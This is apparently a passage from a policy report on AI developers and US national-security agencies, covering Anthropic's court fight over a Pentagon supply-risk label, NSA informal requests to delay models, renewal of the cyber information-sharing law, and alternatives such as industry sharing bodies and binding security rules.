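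The wording of the laws probably explains part of the split, since a stubborn supplier fits more easily under "any person" than under "an adversary". The judges also disagreed about the government's motive. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who supported the Pentagon in court, argued that Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vital supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology" (Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*). That uncertainty is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from someone else, but a weaker reason to label the company a security risk.

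The appeals ruling could affect other developers too. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But the government had conceded in California that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other black-box model. If unpredictability and a disputed contract are enough to justify exclusion, the Pentagon could exclude almost any AI company that argues with it. The technology industry association CCIA warns of more uncertainty for contractors in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026).

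On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

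### Can a company fight one agency and rely on another?

Anthropic kept some working ties with the government after the Defense Department's designation. News reports in April said that NASA and the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, had begun using Mythos. The company's chief executive also had productive talks at the White House that month.

But the separation failed at first. Within about a week of Trump's order, the Treasury, the State Department and others had cut off Claude, and Homeland Security, CISA's parent department, had told staff to block Anthropic's tools. Lin suspended the measures within a month, so agencies could resume using the tools. Anthropic estimated that if the measures returned, it would lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients, and billions of dollars in 2026 alone.

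Anthropic also had a model that the government badly wanted. A smaller developer might have lost its other government relationships and been unable to afford the lawsuits. It might also worry about its security clearance, since the Pentagon agency that clears companies to receive classified information reports to the same defense secretary.

All this evidence is about whether agencies used Anthropic's models. The court rulings don't show whether the NSA kept warning the company about spies, which would be a better test of whether security help continues despite a dispute.

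Working closely with the NSA may also upset some of the staff a lab most needs to keep. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic. The privacy group EPIC complains that the June memorandum replaced detailed protections for civil liberties with general promises (*White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI*, 2026). Defense One reported that NSA deputy director Tim Kosiba said humans would always "double-, triple-check" that the agency's use of AI was legal.

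### Is the NSA regulating AI in secret?

The journalist Jim VandeHei compared the government's private interventions over unreleased models to secret regulation. An ordinary regulator publishes its rules, explains its decisions and can be taken to court. A developer that delays a model at the NSA's private request may have no written decision to challenge, and its competitors can't tell whether officials treated everyone alike.

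The government answers that developers take part voluntarily and that the order of 2 June forbids mandatory licensing. Secrecy also has a purpose. If officials had publicly explained why they wanted a pause during the encryption episode, they would have told foreign spies which research to steal.

Ropes & Gray doubts that the scheme will remain voluntary in practice. Once most large developers join such a scheme, it tends to become the expected standard, and companies that stay out may face informal pressure and reputational damage. Early access for "trusted partners" could also give some companies an advantage over rivals.

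Whether a request is voluntary depends on what happens to a company that refuses it. An export order forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June, and the Pentagon excluded the company over a contract. Neither action was a punishment for refusing a test, but any developer would notice them. The charge that such requests are hidden regulation is therefore at least partly right, even if no official has made a threat.

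Publishing the test questions would help people cheat, but publishing how many models the NSA has asked companies to delay, and for how long, would reveal much less, so keeping those figures secret is harder to justify. The government could also give developers a written reason for a delay and let an official outside the NSA review it.

### Is it legally safe to share information?

A developer that reports an attack might hand over customers' data or evidence of its own poor security. The 2015 information-sharing law protects the developer only if what it shares is about a threat and it first removes personal details that it knows are irrelevant.

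A company's legal protection also depends on where it sends the information. It generally has to use Homeland Security's system to be protected from lawsuits. If it emails the same records directly to the NSA, it may lose that protection, but it keeps others, such as an exemption from public records requests. Ropes & Gray adds that someone could subpoena reports sent to the government's clearinghouse for software flaws, and advises companies to check that the law covers what they share there.

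The government's cyber information-sharing law was in force in early December 2026, but only until 11 December, a date set by a temporary funding bill in September (DiMolfetta, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, 2026). Congress has let the law lapse twice, the first time for about six weeks in autumn 2025 (Bureaucracy Times, *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice*, 2026).

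In November, 35 business groups asked Congress to renew the law for ten years through the annual defence bill. The House version of the bill includes the ten-year renewal, but the Senate version doesn't (Starks, 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*). Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, will accept a long renewal only with new limits on CISA, which he accuses of having threatened free speech. The Trump administration wants a simple extension.

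If the law lapses again, information that companies have already shared stays protected. Companies could still share more, but their lawyers would have to consider the risk each time. An agency can promise to keep a developer's records confidential, but it can't stop the developer's customers from suing.

### What could a company use instead?

| Alternative | Main advantage | What the developer still lacks |
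|---|---|---|
| Private intelligence firm | It works for the developer and sees attacks on many clients | Intercepted messages and the power to arrest |
| Sharing body run by industry | Labs can spot an attacker who targets several of them | Secret intelligence, and a guarantee that rivals will contribute |
| Binding security rules | Careless developers have to improve too | Warnings about particular attacks |

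Companies and government agencies sometimes detect hackers that the other has missed. In December 2020, the security company FireEye discovered that hackers had got into its network through updates to SolarWinds software. The same Russian operation had reached several federal agencies, which hadn't noticed. In 2023, the State Department detected Chinese hackers in its Microsoft email before Microsoft did.

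A developer that buys threat intelligence from only one firm may have large gaps in its coverage. Xander Bouwman and colleagues compared the threat feeds of two leading vendors in 2020. Even for 22 hacking groups that both tracked, the feeds had on average only 2.5 to 4 per cent of their indicators in common. The vendors may have been watching different victims, or many of their indicators may have been of little use. *Who Shares What?* (2024), an analysis of security conferences, cites a study from the Covid-19 pandemic in which combining commercial feeds covered more threats. It also cites evidence that paying outsiders to report flaws works better than internal testing. A developer can combine feeds and pay outsiders to report flaws without government help.

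Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an existing AI industry body, have agreed to share information about threats and weaknesses. Sharing could be especially useful against distillation, but competitors that compare customer records need protection from antitrust and privacy claims. This alternative to government help therefore also depends partly on the 2015 law.

Binding rules deal with a different problem, developers' tendency to spend too little on security. American electricity companies already face mandatory cybersecurity standards, with audits and fines. Since August 2025, EU law has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect them and their physical infrastructure adequately. The word "adequately" is open to dispute, but a more detailed rule could soon be out of date. Inspecting developers would also require many of the specialists that security agencies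 already struggle to hire. But a developer could follow public rules without giving an intelligence agency any influence over its business, and it could challenge those rules in court.
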